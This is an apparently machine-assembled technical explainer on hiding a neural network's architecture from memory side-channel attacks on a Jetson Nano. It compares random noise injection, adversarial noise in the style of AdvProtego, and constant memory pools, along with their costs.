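An attacker who can measure the dummy memory separately can subtract it. The `hidepid` option, which does nothing against the original attack, helps here because it keeps the attacker from looking up how much memory the injector uses. Alternatively, the defender can put the injector inside the inference program, so that the program's reported memory use includes both.

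A second problem is that dummy memory allocated for the CPU does not change the GPU memory figure, the `NvMapMemUsed` line of `/proc/meminfo`. An attacker could ignore the noisy total and read this line instead, which includes the network's weights once the program has placed them in GPU memory. The injector therefore has to allocate GPU memory too, through CUDA. A separate program that uses CUDA takes up memory of its own before its first dummy allocation, which is another reason to put the injector inside the inference program.

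CPU load may also reveal the dummy allocations. In the example above, filling 100 MB occupies one core for about 50 ms, and tegrastats reports the load on each core. If memory use regularly rises during bursts of load on an otherwise idle core, the attacker can tell which rises to ignore. Patwari and colleagues suggest adding noise to the memory, CPU and GPU profiles together, but they warn that this may reduce performance, and they did not build such an injector.

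### The encryption experiment

The only published measurements of memory noise against this attack on a Jetson Nano appear to come from a different test, in which Patwari and colleagues checked whether the attack would survive ordinary background activity. While the network ran, a second program repeatedly encrypted and decrypted random text with AES, a standard cipher. They tried 10 MB, 50 MB and 100 MB of text. With 10 MB of text, total memory use fluctuated by about 10 MB.

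The researchers kept the classifier they had trained on a quiet device with memory, GPU and CPU readings. It identified the right family this often:

| Text in the AES program | Known variants | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| No AES program | 99% | 87.2% |
| 10 MB | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |

At 100 MB the classifier was close to useless. It scored higher on unseen variants than on known ones only because the test sets differ. The unseen set contains five families in equal numbers, so a classifier that labeled every trace a ResNet would score 20% there, compared with 12.5% on the known set.

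The noise protected some model families better than others. At 10 MB, ResNets and DenseNets were the hardest to recognise. Patwari and colleagues think that the classifier probably mistook the larger ResNets for DenseNets or Inception, and the smallest, ResNet18, for a ShuffleNet. At 50 MB, the classifier could still recognise AlexNet and VGG, so an owner who runs VGG16 should not rely on the average of 42.6%.

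It is unclear how much of the fall came from the noise in memory use. AES also keeps the processor busy, and the classifier used CPU and GPU load, so some of its votes came from readings that the encryption disturbed in other ways. Competition for the processor and memory also slows the network, which stretches its curve, so the middle 8 seconds of a run contain a different part of the curve from the one the classifier learned. Separating these effects would require repeating the test with a program that encrypts just as much but never changes its memory use, and with a classifier that uses only memory readings.

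The attacker in this experiment also did not adapt. The classifier had learned only from clean traces, so its failure does not show that the noise removed the information from the traces. An adaptive attacker could retrain on noisy traces or wait for a clean one. Patwari and colleagues point out that an attacker who has recorded the networks on a quiet practice board knows what clean traces look like, and may be able to recognise and discard noisy ones.

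An injector must therefore cover every run. Suppose it is inactive in 5% of them, perhaps because the inference program sometimes starts first after a reboot. After 60 runs, the attacker has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one clean trace. The inference program should wait until the injector is active before it loads the weights.

Patwari and colleagues write that the 100 MB program would slow the network significantly, and they conclude that an owner is unlikely to run such a program beside it. But they give no inference times with and without AES, so a defender cannot work out how much inference slows for each point of accuracy the attack loses.

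### Why large networks are harder to hide

VGG and AlexNet probably remained recognisable because the attacker applies min-max scaling to every trace. After scaling, the effect of the noise depends on how much the network's own memory use varies, so the same 100 MB of noise distorts a large network's trace less than a small one's.

Take two invented networks, one whose memory use swings by 600 MB during the trace and one whose use swings by 150 MB. The injector adds between 0 and 100 MB at random. With enough readings, some low points of the curve will coincide with almost no noise and some high points with almost 100 MB, so the noisy traces span about 700 and 250 MB. The halfway point of each curve, which scales to 0.5 without noise, now lands somewhere in a range:

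| | Swing of 600 MB | Swing of 150 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Span of the noisy trace | 700 MB | 250 MB |
| Halfway point above the lowest reading, with noise | 300 to 400 MB | 75 to 175 MB |
| The same point after scaling | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The noise can hide a quarter-height step in the small network's curve, but the step remains visible in the large network's. The injector would need 400 MB of noise, about a tenth of the board's memory, to spread the large network's halfway point from 0.30 to 0.70 as well.

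A defender therefore has to choose the amount of noise for the largest network on the device, which leaves the least memory free. The injector can be given a fixed memory limit, low enough to fit beside that network. If it instead used whatever memory was free, the noise would shrink whenever a large network ran, and an attacker could roughly estimate the network's size from the amount of noise.

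Rare, tall spikes should add less overhead because they occupy memory only briefly, but the attacker can remove their effect by scaling the trace between, say, its 2nd and 98th percentiles instead of its minimum and maximum.

### What averaging removes

Random noise has a more general weakness, which is that an attacker can average it away. If the injector adds an amount drawn evenly from 0 to W, the noise has a mean of W/2 and a standard deviation, the typical distance from that mean, of

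σ = W / √12.

For W = 100 MB this is about 29 MB. The mean of 50 MB acts as constant padding, which scaling removes.

Now suppose the attacker records N runs of the same network, aligns them in time and averages them point by point. The network's contribution is the same in each run, and the noise is different each time. For independent noise, the standard deviation of the average is

σ_N = W / √(12N).

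Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise from 29 MB to 2.9 MB. At 8 seconds a run, recording them takes about 13 minutes if the network runs back to back. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many runs for the same precision. To keep 29 MB of noise after 100 runs, the injector would have to vary its memory use over a range of 1,000 MB, a quarter of the Nano's memory.

If the noise is evenly distributed, the attacker can estimate memory use at a given moment more accurately by taking the lowest of N readings than by averaging them. The injector never subtracts memory, so the lowest reading lies close to the true value, with an expected distance of W/(N + 1), or about 1 MB after 100 runs. Stray low readings and poor alignment affect the minimum more than the average, so an attacker would probably try both. The defender can make the minimum less accurate by choosing a noise distribution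 in which values near zero are rare.

Both calculations assume that the runs are aligned in time. A program's timing varies from run to run, so averaging misaligned curves blurs their steps. Recording more runs does not fix this, but better alignment does, and the attacker can use large steps, such as the loading of weights, as reference points. Random delays in the network would make alignment harder but would also slow inference. Yan and colleagues consider delays ineffective against attackers who analyse traces with neural networks, which can recognise a pattern even when it has shifted in time.

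As with noise in the reported figures, an attacker may also average within a single trace wherever memory use stays level. An injector can limit this by changing its noise less often. If it draws a new amount every 100 ms, one second of level memory use contains only 10 independent values, and averaging leaves about 9 MB of the 29 MB of noise. If it draws a new amount every second, nearly all of the noise remains. But an amount that never changes during the 8 seconds is only padding. The defender should therefore hold each amount for about as long as the network's steps last.

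An attacker who cannot align the runs can classify each trace separately and take the most frequent answer. With 50 MB of AES text, the classifier picked the right family 42.6% of the time on average. At that rate, if the errors were spread evenly over the other seven families, the most frequent answer among 25 traces would be right well over 90% of the time. The errors in the experiment were not evenly spread, however, and voting reinforces the error for any family that the classifier consistently mistakes for another.

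An earlier experiment on architecture extraction suggests that small independent disturbances do little to hinder an attacker, even one who does not average measurements. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), researchers recorded how much data each step of a network read and wrote. They fed these volumes and other features, such as running time, to a model of the kind used in speech recognition, which predicted the network's sequence of layers. The layer error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true sequence's length. With 5% random noise in the read and write volumes, the average rate was 0.08, the same as without noise. With 30% noise, it rose to only 0.16.

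The model was robust to the noise without retraining. It had learned which layers tend to follow which, as a speech recogniser uses the surrounding words to guess an unclear one. An alternative that examined each layer in isolation made about twice as many errors on clean data. The researchers added the noise to recorded figures from an Nvidia K40, a server GPU, so they did not test a working injector. A memory total also contains less detail than the volumes they used. The result is still a reason to avoid noise that disturbs each reading slightly but leaves the order of the steps intact.

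Larger disturbances can give more protection. Yan and colleagues compared defences against a similar attack on a desktop GPU and report layer error rates of 56% and 58% for two earlier noise-injection methods. Noise computed to mislead the attacker's model worked considerably better.

### Noise that averaging does not remove

One defense against averaging is to repeat the same noise on every run. The injector draws a random pattern once for each network and replays it from the moment the network starts to load. An attacker who averages 100 runs gets a precise curve of the network's memory use combined with the pattern. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty of 29 MB, because all 100 runs contain the same draw.

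Injected noise protects the network only while its pattern stays secret. If all devices in a product line shared a pattern, an attacker could buy one and study it. The pattern should therefore depend on a random key that each device stores where ordinary accounts cannot read it. The attacker must also be unable to trigger the injector. Otherwise, someone with an account on the device could run a network whose noise-free memory curve is known, subtract that curve and recover the pattern. If the injector accepts requests only from the protected program and uses a different pattern for each network, the attacker learns nothing useful this way.

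If a fixed pattern happens to leave the outline of the memory-use curve visible, it does so on every run, whereas fresh noise protects some runs better than others. The defender can check a candidate pattern against clean traces before adopting it. Adding smaller fresh noise to the fixed pattern would also make the pattern slower to measure.

Another way to counter averaging is to synchronize the noise with the inference. If an injector runs on its own clock, its changes fall at different points in each run, and averaging removes them. Changes triggered by the network's progress line up across runs, so averaging doesn't remove them. The *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* describes an early hardware design of this kind, the Trusted Inference Engine, which can make fake memory accesses when the network uses less bandwidth. This design hides traffic on the memory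 bus rather than total memory use, but a software injector could follow the same rule by allocating dummy memory when the network releases some.

Poorly designed noise may itself leak information. For example, an injector that allocates one block at every layer boundary would show the attacker where the boundaries are. One that fills every dip completely holds memory use constant, which is a different defence with its own drawbacks. Designs for dedicated neural-network chips, such as *NeuroPlug* (2024), work at the hardware level.

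The defender can also limit how often an attacker sees the same curve. If a camera keeps its network loaded, the attacker needs 100 restarts to collect 100 loading curves. A hostile program can weaken this protection if it can cause restarts, for instance by using up memory until the network crashes. An owner can prevent that by capping each program's memory.

Keeping the network loaded does not limit the number of inferences. A camera that processes 20 frames a second completes 100 inferences in 5 seconds. If each inference takes 34 ms, the attacker gets about 21 readings per inference and can average them across frames. How much the readings would reveal depends on the software. PyTorch, for example, keeps freed GPU memory and reuses it for the next image, so total memory use may barely change after the first few images.

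### What the noise costs on a 4 GB board

Dummy allocations of up to 100 MB use at most 2.5% of the Nano's memory, and allocations of 400 MB use 10%. The injector's peak use matters because it may coincide with the network's. VGG16, VGG19, ResNet101 and ResNet152 ran out of memory on the Nano even without an injector when Patwari and colleagues repeated their attack with TensorFlow.

When memory runs short, Linux first moves pages that programs have not used lately into swap space. NVIDIA's standard setup for the Nano compresses this swap space and keeps it in the same 4 GB of memory. Dummy pages are likely to be swapped out, since the injector writes to them once and then leaves them alone. If they consist almost entirely of zeros, they compress to almost nothing and total memory use falls again, so the noise vanishes when memory is tightest. tegrastats also reports swap use, which gives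 the attacker another measurement. Filling the dummy pages with random data keeps them from compressing. Locking them in memory keeps them from being swapped out, but ordinary accounts can normally lock only small amounts.

If swapping is not enough, the kernel terminates a process to recover its memory. This might be the inference program, which is usually the largest. The defender can mark the injector as the process to terminate first, which requires no special privileges. In a shortage, the device then loses its protection but the network keeps running. A hostile program could exploit this by taking up memory until the kernel terminates the injector, and then recording traces without the noise. The remedy is again to cap how much memory each untrusted program may allocate.

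Injecting random noise across a 100 MB range uses little memory bandwidth, because only changes in the amount of memory held use any. If the injector draws a new amount every 100 ms, it adds about 17 MB per draw on average, counting draws that release memory as zero. That comes to 167 MB per second, or 0.7% of the Nano's peak bandwidth of 25.6 GB per second. At two microseconds a page, this would take about 9% of one processor core, so the injector would run out of processor time before bandwidth.

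Even that share matters when a device has few cores. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that two of the Jetson Nano's four cores handled the heavy load of inference, compared with three on the newer Orin Nano, and that inference processes compete for both CPU and GPU. An injector interferes least with inference on a core the inference program does not use, but its activity is easier to spot there in per-core load figures.

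The injector uses much more bandwidth if it keeps rewriting its buffers, which it might do to disturb attackers who measure contention. Rewriting 100 MB ten times a second uses 1 GB per second, about 4% of peak bandwidth. Rewriting it a hundred times a second uses 10 GB per second, or 39%, and actual use may be higher because processors often read data from memory before overwriting it.

Measurements on the Nano give some idea of how much interference a network can tolerate. In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2023) ran HopeNet-Lite, a small network that estimates the direction of a driver's head, on the board's GPU. An inference took 34 ms alone and 37 ms alongside a CPU program that builds a map from camera images and locates the camera on it. Adding programs designed to overload one part of the processor's shared cache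 raised the time to 48 ms. That figure is uncertain, because a later table gives about 36 ms for what seems to be the same combination. These programs also attacked the cache, whereas an injector that rewrites large buffers would mostly load main memory.

Bechtel and Yun tested bandwidth more directly by restricting the GPU's access to memory in 32 steps. HopeNet-Lite's inference time did not change until about halfway through the scale. At the strictest setting it roughly doubled to 73 ms, which would exceed the 50 ms available for each inference at 20 frames a second. HopeNet-Lite evidently doesn't need all the available bandwidth, so a modest injector should hardly slow it. A larger network may have less bandwidth to spare.

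The worst slowdowns come from programs that only write to memory. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) ran YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, on a simulated chip alongside one to four such programs. Four programs with buffers large enough to spill into main memory made the network 2.5 times slower, while programs whose buffers fit in the cores' own small caches did not slow it. The chip was not a Jetson, but its processor and accelerator also shared the memory system.

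If the injector uses the GPU for its dummy traffic, it also slows some layers more than others. *PairSight* (2026) reports that operations limited by arithmetic kept almost their full speed alongside other GPU work, while some limited by memory took more than twice as long. The slowdown depended on which operation ran alongside, so an owner cannot predict it from a single measurement. This unevenness would also change the relative durations of the network's steps, which may further confuse a static attacker.

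The defender can reduce this overhead by limiting the injector's bandwidth. *DeepPicar* (2017) tested bandwidth limits with a neural network that steers a small car. The network needed about 400 MB per second for full performance, and memory-intensive programs running beside it degraded its control loop. Limiting those programs' bandwidth with a kernel module protected the network. An injector that changes its allocations slowly may not need this module, since it can pause between writes.

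An injector may harm other programs more than the protected network. On Bechtel and Yun's board, the mapping program estimated the camera's position with a typical error of 3 cm when it ran alone. Running HopeNet-Lite beside it raised the error to more than 80 cm, although the program still processed over 97% of the images. An owner who tests an injector by timing only the network would miss this kind of damage.

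## Noise computed to mislead the attacker's classifier

Adversarial examples, one of the reasons a leaked architecture is dangerous, can also help the defender. If an attacker uses a trained classifier to identify networks from their traces, the defender can fool it with small, well-chosen changes to those traces. Computed noise can be smaller than random noise because it moves every reading in the direction that brings the classifier closer to a mistake, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

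A very simple classifier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it multiplies each of n readings by a weight w[i], adds up the results and picks one of two families depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If the defender shifts every reading by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, the sum falls by

ε · Σ |w[i]|.

If the directions are random, the sum typically changes by only

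ε · √(Σ w[i]²).

When all the weights are the same size, computed noise moves the sum √n times as far as random noise of the same size, where n is the number of readings. For a trace of 5,000 readings, random noise would have to be about 71 times as large to have the same effect. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond almost linearly to small changes, and the same method works on them.

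### Earlier uses of the idea

Researchers first tried this defence on cryptographic hardware. In 2019 Picek, Jap and Bhasin presented a poster proposing to add adversarial disturbances to power traces, and Inci, Eisenbarth and Sunar used such disturbances to keep hardware performance counters from revealing which application was running. *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) describes a way to insert chosen instructions into a cipher's code during compilation. In tests these instructions also defeated template attacks, an older statistical method that uses no neural network.

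Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, then applied the idea to neural networks. They protected an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can configure, by adding small circuits that draw power at computed moments. They say that most earlier researchers had evaluated their noise only in simulation or on existing datasets, without producing it on a real machine. AdvProtego, presented in 2026 at the hardware-security conference HOST, extends Yan and colleagues' system to the CPU cache and GPU memory.

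On the GPU, AdvProtego defends against the layer-reconstruction attack from *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. That attack follows the network one kernel (a single program that the GPU runs) at a time. A typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels. In principle, the attacker gets each kernel's memory traffic and running time by physically probing the buses, but the researchers used an NVIDIA profiling tool instead.

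### Two definitions of a misled attacker

Let T be the trace, δ the noise, f the attacker's model, which turns a trace into an architecture, and M the victim's true architecture. AdvProtego offers the defender two objectives. One is to make the recovered architecture as different from the true one as possible:

maximise over δ: L(f(T + δ), M),

where L measures the difference between two architectures. The other is to make it perform badly:

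minimise over δ: Acc(f(T + δ)),

where Acc is the accuracy of a network that the attacker trains with the recovered architecture.

The second objective exists because a wrong architecture may still perform well. In the 2023 experiments, Yan and colleagues tested three older noise methods on networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. All three made the attacker recover largely wrong architectures. But after the researchers trained them, those architectures classified 96.1% to 97.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.4% for the victims' own networks.

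Minimising accuracy directly would be slow, because every candidate noise pattern would require training a new network. AdvProtego therefore looks for a bad architecture first. It uses neural architecture search, which normally rewards a program for proposing accurate designs, and reverses the reward from accuracy to one minus accuracy. For CIFAR-10 the search settled on a single convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, which reached 40.0% accuracy when the victims averaged 60.3%. The noise then only has to steer the attacker's model towards this architecture, M_w:

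minimise over δ: L(f(T + δ), M_w).

### How AdvProtego computes the noise

The defender does most of the work in advance, on hardware like the victim's, and begins by running many networks and recording their traces. For the CPU and GPU experiments, Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks of 6 to 112 layers from common building blocks.

Next, because the defender cannot see the attacker's model, it trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, to predict the sequence of layers from a trace. The defender knows all the surrogate's weights, so standard software can calculate how a small change in any reading would affect the prediction. Noise that misleads one model often misleads others trained for the same task. The defence depends on this property, known as transferability.

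Traces of the same network vary from run to run, so noise computed for one trace may fail on the next. AdvProtego therefore computes a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern meant to work on all of them. It also uses a mask, which marks the positions where the defender can inject noise. On the GPU the mask excludes kernel running times, because they are hard to control precisely, and leaves the read and write volumes. Starting from zero noise, the algorithm takes the traces one at a time:

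1. It removes the noise from every position that the mask forbids.
2. It adds the remaining noise to the current trace.
3. It alters the noisy trace to make the surrogate's prediction worse or, for the second objective, to bring it closer to M_w.
4. It subtracts the original trace. The difference becomes the new noise.
5. It limits this noise to values that the injector can produce.

The loop applies the mask only at the start of each round. A defender who implements the loop should apply the mask once more after the last trace, unless the limits in step 5 already have the same effect.

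For the first objective, step 3 uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves every reading by the same amount ε:

T′ = T + ε · sign(∇L).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each reading to increase the surrogate's error. For the second objective, AdvProtego uses projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Steering a model to one particular wrong answer is harder than causing just any error. In 2023 the researchers first tried computing a separate pattern for each trace and averaging the patterns, but for this objective the average worked poorly on new traces.

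### From numbers to memory traffic

The computed noise is a list of arbitrary numbers, while an injector can produce only certain amounts. AdvProtego first quantises the noise, which means rounding it to the available levels. If R is the highest level, the calculation should be

level[i] = round(R · (δ[i] − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)).

The published formula multiplies by δ_max − δ_min and divides by R, which looks like a misprint. The FPGA version had 321 levels, numbered 0 to 320.

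The defender then calibrates the commands, because a program that makes the GPU read a certain amount of data may cause less traffic than expected, for instance if the cache already holds some of it. They run each command, measure the resulting noise, and sort the commands by their measured effect into a lookup table. They then adjust the commands until the differences between intended and measured noise add up to less than a set limit.

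When the protected network runs, the injector works through a list of commands. Each command specifies an amount of data to read, an amount to write and a time. Small dummy kernels carry out the commands alongside the network. The injector needs no administrator rights and leaves the network unchanged.

### Measuring the damage

AdvProtego's main results are layer error rates. If s is the true sequence of layers, s′ the one the attacker recovers, and |s| the number of layers in s, then

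LER = D(s′, s) / |s|,

where D is the smallest number of corrections that turn s′ into s.

The rate can exceed 100%, but only when the recovered sequence is longer than the true one. Suppose a network has 4 layers and the attacker recovers 10, none of them of a type that occurs in the network. Correcting the sequence takes 4 substitutions and 6 deletions, so the rate is 10/4, or 250%. An attacker who recovered no layers would score exactly 100%.

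An error rate of 156.7% is not necessarily safer than one of 100%, because an attacker who notices that the output is nonsense can discard it. The attacker could still guess a typical sequence, such as repeated blocks of convolution, normalisation and activation, and would get some of the layers right. Yan and colleagues do not report how well such a guess would do, so it is hard to tell how much useful information remains at any given error rate.

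### Results on the GPU

Yan and colleagues ran the GPU tests on an RTX 4080, a desktop card with its own memory, using networks that classify ImageNet images. They limited every noise method to 1 KB of extra reads or writes, but did not say whether the limit applied to each command or to a whole run. The table combines their comparison with an ablation, in which they removed one part of AdvProtego at a time. The two columns of figures come from separate tests, one for each objective.

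| Defence | Layer error rate | Accuracy lost by the recovered network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvProtego, complete | 156.7% | 10.3 points |
| Without the search for a bad architecture | not applicable | 0.8 points |
| Without the mask | 76.6% | 6.5 points |
| Without accumulating noise over many traces | 65.6% | 3.4 points |
| Without quantisation and calibration | 17.1% | 1.5 points |
| Random noise | 56.3% | not stated |
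| Random noise added to a sine wave | 57.7% | not stated |
| The adversarial method from the 2019 poster | 1.6% | not stated |

Computed noise caused nearly three times as many errors as random noise under the same limit. On Caltech256, another image collection, it reached 131.9%, and the recovered networks lost 19.4 points of accuracy.

The largest loss in the ablation came from removing quantisation and calibration. Without them, the computed noise was much less effective (17.1%) than random noise, even though the surrogate and the algorithm were unchanged. Computed noise works only if the machine reproduces it closely, whereas random noise is still random after the hardware distorts it. The 1.6% for the 2019 method is consistent with this, since its inventors designed it for recorded power traces and never had to generate the noise on a GPU. A defender who copies the algorithm but skips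 the measurements may get less protection than from random noise.

Inference took 0.09% longer with the GPU injector running. Yan and colleagues also tested networks from ResNet18 to ResNet152 and found no measurable slowdown at any size, which they attribute to the injector running separately from the network. The injector also added very little traffic, and the 0.09% figure would not apply to a version that used more memory or bandwidth.

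### Attackers with a different model

The transfer tests ran on the FPGA, so they concern power traces. The surrogate had three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, and two recurrent layers, which carry information along the sequence. Three of the attackers used the surrogate's design but with one, two or five convolutional layers, and another used a small transformer. Yan and colleagues report that computed noise caused considerably higher layer error rates than random noise for every attacker.

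The noise reduced these attackers' final accuracy less than the surrogate's. On CIFAR-10, the networks recovered by the surrogate were 17.4 points less accurate than the victims, and those recovered by the other models were 10.4 to 15.2 points less accurate. In the 2023 figures, the noise also rarely led these attackers to the intended architecture. Their layer error rates on CIFAR-10, measured against that target, were between 78% and 97.5%. They recovered some other architecture that happened to be worse than the victim's.

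A poor surrogate weakens the defence. When Yan and colleagues used surrogates that had learned the attack less well, the protection changed as follows:

| Surrogate's own layer error rate without noise | Layer error rate under the defence | Accuracy lost by the recovered network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 156.7% | 10.3 points |
| 14.3% | 140.1% | 8.7 points |
| 38.2% | 80.3% | 4.9 points |
| 80.4% | 77.9% | 4.1 points |

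Even the last surrogate, which could barely carry out the attack, produced more effective noise than the random methods did. The defender apparently doesn't need to match the attacker's skill, though a surrogate that gets most layers right is worth the extra training.

### Attackers who know about the noise

Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of adapting attacker. The first applied standard protections against adversarial examples to power traces from the FPGA. Resizing the traces or reducing them to 8 bits did not help the attacker recover the true architecture, but it did interfere with the defence's second objective, which was to steer the attacker towards a chosen bad architecture. The attacker's layer error rate relative to that architecture rose from 15.3% to about 46%, and the recovered networks lost only 1.2 or 1.3 points of accuracy instead of 2.2. Randomised smoothing, which trains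 the attacker's model on traces with added random noise, gave the attacker no advantage. All of these tests used MNIST, where even the worst architecture was only 2.9 points less accurate than the victims, so the defence could reduce the attacker's accuracy only slightly even without these countermeasures.

The second kind of attacker filtered the GPU traces. Removing high frequencies reduced the layer error rate from 157% to 123%, replacing each reading with the median of its neighbours reduced it to 96%, and combining smoothing with frequency filtering reduced it to 89%. The best filter therefore removed over 40% of the errors, even though it was a generic method not designed for this noise. That is a larger improvement than the "marginal" one Yan and colleagues describe.

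The attacker in these tests never retrained on traces that contained AdvProtego's noise, which is the most obvious response to such a defence. A universal perturbation is the same on every run, so averaging many runs does not remove it, but the defended traces of a network are also about as repeatable as the originals. An attacker with labelled examples of these traces could train a new classifier that treats the noise as part of the network's signature. If the defence came as a package that anyone could apply to a ResNet or a VGG, collecting those examples would take little more effort than the original attack.

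The defender can make this harder by training several surrogates from different random starting points, computing a pattern with each, and keeping secret which pattern a device uses. An attacker could respond by generating many such patterns and training on all of them. Yan and colleagues did not test either strategy.

The classifier can also keep learning while the defender develops the noise. *Defensive ML* (2023) trains a neural network to generate noise in competition with a classifier, and uses it against two attacks, one based on memory contention and the other on power readings. The memory defence requires new hardware that reacts within nanoseconds, which the owner of a Jetson cannot add. The power defence is software and reacts within milliseconds, about as fast as tegrastats takes readings. *FriendlyFoe* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach further. Neither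 defence was built to hide which neural network is running.

### What carries over to a Jetson Nano

AdvProtego's GPU noise would have no effect on the 2022 attack. Its dummy kernels read and write an existing buffer, which creates memory traffic but does not change how much memory the device has in use, however much data they transfer. Allocating 1 KB of new memory would not help either, because tegrastats reports whole megabytes.

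The results might apply more directly to an attacker who measures traffic for each kernel on the Nano, but that attack is unproven there. Wang and colleagues found that on cards with separate memory, traffic and running times become less informative when the software moves pages between CPU and GPU on demand. A kernel's running time then includes waiting for pages, which varies from run to run. The Nano's CPU and GPU share one physical memory, so its kernels do not have this wait. However, the CPU's traffic would mix with the GPU's in any measurement on the bus, since both pass through the same memory chips.

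The general procedure can still guide the design of noise that hides total memory use, although almost every part would have to change. The defender would collect traces on a Nano through the same interfaces as the attacker and train a surrogate to predict the architecture family instead of a sequence of layers. The surrogate should include min-max scaling, since a pattern that looks effective in megabytes may disappear once the attacker rescales the trace. It should also take CPU and GPU load as input, because the injector changes both whenever it fills pages.

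The published attack uses a time-series forest, whose decision trees have no gradient. The defender could train a neural network as a surrogate and hope that the noise also misleads the forest, but AdvProtego's transfer tests covered only neural networks. Differential evolution needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can search for noise against the forest directly. It tries many candidate patterns, combines the best ones and repeats. According to Yan and colleagues, the 2020 work on ciphers used this method. Since Patwari and colleagues built their attack from a free library with default settings, a defender could run the search against a close copy of it.

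A set of limits would have to replace the mask. Injected memory can never be negative and must stay under a cap that leaves room for the network. It also cannot rise arbitrarily fast, because at the illustrative two microseconds per page, the injector can add only about 3 MB between two readings. Each step of the algorithm would have to adjust the noise so that it meets all these limits.

Computed noise also loses part of its advantage over random noise when it changes more slowly. The factor of 71 in the example above depends on the defender being able to choose each of 5,000 readings separately. If the injector changes its allocation every 100 ms, it makes only 80 choices in 8 seconds, and the factor falls to √80, or about 9. In that simple model, 11 MB of computed noise would still have the same effect as 100 MB of random noise.

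Calibration would probably take the most work. The defender would have to issue each allocation on a busy board, check how much and how soon the tegrastats total changes, and correct the commands. Timing matters because a pattern computed for when the weights load may do little if it starts half a second late. Running the injector inside the inference program would also help with timing. The board would only have to store and replay the pattern, since the defender can train the surrogate and run the search on a larger computer.

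Such a defence would have to beat a simple alternative. In the encryption experiment by Patwari and colleagues, the program handling 100 MB of text reduced a static attacker's accuracy to near chance without a surrogate or calibration. Computed noise would be worth using if it achieved the same with perhaps 10 or 20 MB and little processor time, or if it worked better against a retrained classifier.

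## Keeping memory use constant or changing the compiled network

A defender can try to flatten the memory curve instead of hiding it under noise. Min-max scaling cancels out a fixed block of padding, so the extra memory helps only if the network allocates its memory inside that block.

### Serving the network from a reserved pool

A memory pool is a large block of memory that a program takes from the operating system once and then divides up itself. When the network needs 20 MB for its weights, the program takes 20 MB from the pool and returns it when the network releases the weights. Neither step changes the total memory use that the operating system reports, as long as the program has already written to every page of the pool.

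The attacker then records a rise when the program creates the pool, a level stretch, and a fall when the program exits, whichever network it runs. At the illustrative two microseconds per page, creating a 600 MB pool takes about 0.3 seconds. If a background service creates the pool when the board starts and never releases it, later traces show neither the rise nor the fall.

The common inference programs differ in how close they come to this:

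| Software | How it takes memory | How to get a constant pool |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Takes GPU memory in blocks as the network asks for it, and keeps freed blocks for reuse | Allocate and free one large block before loading the network |
| TensorFlow | By default, reserves nearly all available GPU memory at the start | Keep the default or set a fixed limit |
| TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software | Takes memory for the weights when it loads a compiled network, and for intermediate results when it prepares to run it | Supply an allocator that hands out memory from a pool |
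| TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers | Puts intermediate results in an array whose size the application fixes in advance | Give every network an array of the same size |

Microcontrollers rarely need this protection because they usually run a single program, with no malicious program alongside it to read the total memory use. On a Jetson, a memory pool can leave some memory use exposed. PyTorch serves requests of up to 1 MB from separate 2 MB blocks, so these requests can still raise the total after the program has set up a large block. PyTorch also normally reads the weights into CPU memory and then copies them to the GPU. Both copies count towards the total on a board with unified memory, but a GPU pool covers only the GPU copy.

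The attack of Patwari and colleagues also succeeded on TensorFlow, so TensorFlow's default of reserving a pool of GPU memory may already have failed as a defense. If they kept that default, the attack still got enough signal from outside the pool, through CPU memory or load readings. But they may have switched it off, as many Jetson users do to leave memory for other programs, in which case their result is not evidence about pools.

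Reading the weights from storage can also reveal their size, because Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory and reports the total size of these copies in the `Cached` line of `/proc/meminfo`. Loading a 575 MB file can raise that line by 575 MB even if every weight ends up in the pool. The program can avoid this by bypassing the cache when it reads the file, or the defender can pad all weight files to the same length.

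Even small variations in memory use that remain after pooling matter, because the attacker's min-max scaling stretches them to the full range from 0 to 1. If the pool absorbs all but 3 MB of variation, the classifier still receives a curve with four distinct levels. If the trace also includes the creation of a 600 MB pool, those 3 MB take up only 0.5% of the range, but an attacker who adapts can cut off the beginning. The defender should therefore scale the flat part of the trace on its own and check it for remaining variation. Variation well below 1 MB mostly disappears because tegrastats reports whole megabytes.

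Even if total memory use stays constant, an attacker can still observe GPU and CPU load, and either is enough to identify most known variants. The argument for memory pools is also based on how memory allocators work, so a defender who relies on a pool should measure its effect with a retrained classifier.

### What padding costs

The pool must be as large as the largest network the defender wants to imitate. With 32-bit weights, VGG19 takes up about 575 MB and SqueezeNet 1.0 about 5 MB. Padding SqueezeNet to the size of VGG19 therefore uses about 570 MB of extra memory, or 14% of the Nano's 4 GB.

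Intermediate results add less memory than the weights, because the largest ones in VGG19 measure 224 × 224 × 64 values, or about 13 MB each, and the program needs only a few at a time. If the program holds both the CPU and GPU copies of the weights while loading, the pool has to cover about 1,150 MB, or 28% of the board's memory. Loading the file in small pieces avoids most of the second copy. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which the Nano's GPU supports, halves the padding to about 285 MB.

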